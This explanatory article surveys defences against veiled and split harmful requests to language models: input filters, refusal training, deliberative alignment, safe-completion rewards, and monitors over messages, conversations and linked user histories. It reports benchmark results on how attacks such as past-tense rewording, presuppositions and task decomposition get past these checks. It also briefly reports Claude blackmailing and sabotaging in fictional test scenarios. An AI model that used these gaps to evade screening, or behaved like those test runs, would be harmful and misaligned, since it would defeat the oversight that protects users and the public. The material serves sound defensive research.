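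OpenAI is about to close its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

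OpenAI's deprecations page gives no reason for the closure. In the company's developer forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that OpenAI was trying to save money. The announcement doesn't connect the closure with attacks on refusal.

The closure doesn't affect models whose weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can use every defence described here, including the probe, or skip them all. No vendor screens the data or writes the first sentence of the answer. The developer can only strengthen the model before release, and Guo and colleagues' results show that extra refusal training may achieve little.

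An attacker with open weights also has little reason to use harmless data, since openly harmful examples usually work at least as well and there is no filter to get past. For open models, these defences mainly help people who want to keep refusal but might lose it by accident, such as a company adapting a model for customer support. These users have to choose to apply the defences, and many may not know that ordinary training data can weaken refusal.

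## Training and screening for meaning instead of wording

Filters designed to catch strange-looking text do little against implicit references. Wu and colleagues tested three published filters on their own attack, using the last prompts they had sent GPT-4o for each of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained a refusal phrase after the opening message, which disguises the request, and after the follow-up, which asks for more detail.

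| Filter | Opening message | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| SmoothLLM | 9 | 9 |
| Perplexity filter | 8 | 8 |
| Erase-and-Check | 4 | 30 |

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and changes some characters in each, which disrupts attacks that depend on an exact string of odd characters. The perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

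exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)).

If a typical token has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is about 10. For a string of random characters, it can reach the thousands. But when a user asks the film assistant what happens to the detective "there", the question is ordinary English with low perplexity. Changing a few letters leaves its meaning intact, so neither filter detects it.

Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety classifier on what remains, which can expose a harmful sentence surrounded by padding. The opening messages in this attack contain no such sentence. By the follow-up, the conversation includes the model's first answer, which may already contain harmful text, and this probably explains why refusals rose to 30%. Most of the prompts had already worked on GPT-4o, so the test measures only what the filters add after the model's own training has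 failed to stop the attack.

### Broader refusal training and its price

The most direct remedy is to train the model on veiled requests paired with refusals. For past-tense requests, this helped GPT-3.5 Turbo much more than Qwen2.5-7B, and it made both models refuse harmless requests more often.

That problem may come partly from how training refusals are written. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split a typical refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the answers to the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B then answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest contain harmless ones that sound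 harmful.

| Training answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Leaving out the stock statement greatly reduced over-refusal, and naming the requested action reduced it further, but these changes also led to a few more answers to harmful requests. Mistral-7B followed the same pattern, with a slightly larger increase in such answers. After training on rationales that named the action, it answered 6% of AdvBench requests and 8% of MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 1% and 0% after training on the full refusals.

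Kim and Kim argue that a stock statement teaches the model to associate refusal with single words. To test this, they restored the statement only in answers to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as how to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% to 90% when they chose other words. Compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when they chose "money", but it also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other four words. A stock opening may therefore increase refusals even without a link to a particular word. Opening every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" also increased over-refusal, although the phrase expresses no refusal.

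The results give little sign that a model that depends less on alarming words is better at recognising harm in innocent ones. On four collections of harmful requests, some of them disguised, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on full refusals. For Mistral, the rates were 15% and 16%. None of the collections tests implicit references separately.

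### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method of training a model to consult a safety policy in its written reasoning before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) outlines the procedure, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. Developers assign each training request to a safety category with its own written policy. They give a reasoning model the request and the policy, tell it to consult the policy, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. The developers then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, without the policy, and follow this with reinforcement learning.

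Suppose the film studio's policy forbids revealing the ending, including through its consequences. If a user asks whether the detective could return in a sequel, a model that can see the policy might reason that an honest answer would reveal his death, and decline. After training, the model should reason the same way without seeing the policy. This training suits implicit requests in principle, because the model has a chance to work out what a question implies before it answers.

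Other groups have built their own versions. *STAR-1* (2025) supplies written policies for eight safety categories, based partly on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a strong reasoning model to write the training examples for a weaker one. Larger teacher models handled the training requests more safely, so the quality of the examples depends on which model writes them.

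An example from Yuan and colleagues suggests that wording can still influence a model trained with the method. They sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation but refused the one that began by asking how to set off the charge. In the published extracts from its reasoning, o3 refers to the policy only for the request it refused. A model must identify a policy as relevant before it can apply it, and a veiled request makes that harder.

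This is one pair of prompts, chosen to illustrate a weakness, and both name their subject. The past-tense attack is broader evidence because it also worked on most requests to o1-preview, though this early version may not have had the same training as the finished o1. More reasoning when answering is not a complete remedy either, since Chen and colleagues' presupposition attack still mostly worked on Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning.

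### Judging the answer instead of the request

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what it rewards. Yuan and colleagues call the new method safe-completions. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new reward for a response is

r = h · s,

where s is the safety of the response under the policy and h is its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked as well as offering a good alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal.

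Suppose a user asks the film assistant how the thriller ends. Revealing the ending might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, giving a reward of 0.2. Describing the premise and offering a review without spoilers might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. Training would therefore favour the last response.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The test is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may give general information about how car thieves work, but not a detailed procedure. It should still decline if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

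This change helps defend against implicit requests. The question about the sequel looks innocent, but an answer that explains the detective's death states the forbidden information explicitly. A reward based on the answer penalises such an answer however the user phrased the question.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use. Dual-use prompts seem legitimate but could be harmful if answered in detail. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two kinds. Responses were also more helpful, and the remaining unsafe ones were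 less severe. The helpfulness scores cover only safe responses, so the two models' averages in each comparison come from somewhat different sets of answers.

The dual-use prompts are the closest thing to implicit requests in these tests. They leave the user's purpose unclear but may still name the harmful content, so the results do not show how well the method works when the model has to infer that content. The method is also limited when a user splits a task into harmless parts, because each answer can be safe by itself. GPT-5, which had this training, completed most of the split tasks in DecompBench. Replacing some refusals with partial answers may also help a user who combines them.

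### Training on reasons for good conduct

A developer can't write an example for every possible implication, so it matters whether training on some situations changes behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using misconduct by Claude itself. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

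The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the new answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

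A very different dataset, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, matched that result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. Training on this advice also improved results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on situations like the test had not improved results on separate audits. The quality of the explanations was crucial. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act.

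Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Like the previous result, this supports the idea that a model can learn a principle from training and apply it in unfamiliar situations.

These tests did not include implicit requests. A model tempted to blackmail someone has to behave well in a situation that is described openly, but to refuse a veiled request it must notice what the user means. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. Such training may suit requests reworded in the past tense, since that is a single kind of rewording, but a request can be implied in far more ways.

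Another team at the same company is less optimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results on ethical advice are compatible with this, and are notable because so much other training failed to carry over. Given Lindsey's finding, though, a model trained on one kind of veiled request may not recognise another. If training leaves such gaps, a vendor needs a way to catch harmful exchanges from outside the model.

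### Screening one message at a time

The external check that needs the least compute is a classifier that reads each request by itself. It works poorly on split tasks. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts derived from two sets of difficult science questions, one that leading models answer and one that they refuse. The classifier had to tell which set a prompt came from. Its AUROC was 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60, not far above chance, on fragments of a split question.

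Brown and colleagues then trained the classifier on a fifth of the prompts. AUROC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for fragments. The fragments therefore contained some signal, but even a classifier trained on this attack missed much of it. The harmless prompts in the test are also technical, so they are harder to distinguish from harmful prompts than everyday conversation would be. Including them makes the test more realistic, since a vendor would not want to block working scientists.

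A classifier that screens answers has more evidence than one that screens requests, because an answer may contain harmful content that the request left out. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested a similar approach on agents. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message, and judged the action in it, caught 78.4% of harmful split tasks while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Brown and colleagues used different tasks, so comparing the two results does not show how much it helps to screen answers instead of requests.

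Lindsey argues that monitoring a model's internal states is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. There is little evidence that probes trained on these states would help with implicit requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe scored a harmful answer as more benign when it followed the earlier messages of a Crescendo conversation. When Brown and colleagues plotted the internal states of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions, jailbreak prompts mostly fell near refused questions, but fragments of split questions mostly fell near questions that models answer. A two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in those states, so a trained probe might still separate the fragments from the answered questions. Neither study gives a detection rate for a probe on implicit requests.

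### Reading the whole conversation

A monitor that sees the whole conversation can connect a reference to what it refers to. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. For tasks split across requests, they used 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences, typically seven requests long. A Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools.

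They also measured timing, giving a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. The table gives results, in per cent, for four monitors built on Gemma 4, with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent message, for its action | 78.4 | 33.4 |
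| Whole conversation, for its overall purpose | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 93.2 | 49.5 |

Context clearly helps with detection. The poor timing was almost entirely due to early flags, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag can still prevent harm, but it may interrupt a user before there is good evidence against them. The timing figures in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the flagging thresholds on the same conversations they tested on. With thresholds set on separate data, the share flagged on time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

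The monitors also had trouble with refusals. In one test, the agent refused as soon as the first harmful step came up, but on most models the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. In a system that blocks flagged conversations, they would interrupt users needlessly, though a vendor looking for malicious users might find them useful.

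With a false-alarm rate of 10%, most of a monitor's flags in ordinary use would be wrong. If one in every 1,000 conversations were harmful, 100,000 conversations would include 100 harmful ones. A monitor that catches 95.6% of those would flag about 96, along with 9,990 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A vendor could use such a monitor to choose conversations for a slower check, but not to block users automatically.

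### Linking separate conversations

When a user spreads a task across several conversations, a screening system that sees only one at a time has too little information, even if it understands that conversation perfectly. Brown and colleagues cite a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked how to build a bomb.

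Their own monitor scores each of a user's prompts, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and gives them to a language model that decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama-3-70B in that role, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the specially trained version of Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends on how well the model can reason about several prompts together. The researchers built the user histories artificially from their two sets of questions and warn that split requests can still often get past the monitor.

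Liao and colleagues used a small model to search a store of past queries, rather than a single user's history, for those that seem to serve the same hidden purpose as a new query. A second model then reads the queries together and decides whether the purpose is harmful. For the thriller, the search would have to connect a question about who goes to the lighthouse with one about who takes over the detective's office. Ordinary search by similarity of meaning might miss this connection, so the researchers trained the search model on groups of questions that came from the same original goal.

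They tested it on reworded queries, with each of four models as the classifier. The table shows what percentage of harmful queries each classifier caught and what percentage of its flags were correct, with one or five related queries.

| Classifier | Caught, one | Caught, five | Correct flags, one | Correct flags, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8 | 72.0 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
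| Qwen3-14B | 38.8 | 58.5 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 76.5 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

Adding related queries improved detection by about 18 to 27 points and barely reduced the share of flags that were correct. That share depends heavily on how common harmful queries are in the test. If half the test queries were harmful, the last row would mean that Llama wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless queries when given five related queries. At that rate, most of its flags would be wrong in real traffic, where harmful queries are much rarer.

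The search itself was also less accurate under more realistic conditions. In a store with 50,000 real user queries, the top result came from the right group 95.7% of the time. When Liao and colleagues added queries that looked similar but served other purposes, this fell to 77.2%. When they added further competing groups, the search models they compared found the right match for only 51% to 62% of harmful queries, against 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

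A wrong match can make an innocent user look dangerous, because the classifier may combine unrelated questions into a plan nobody had. The method also requires the vendor to keep and search users' past conversations, which raises questions of consent and access. Liao and colleagues therefore propose it as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.
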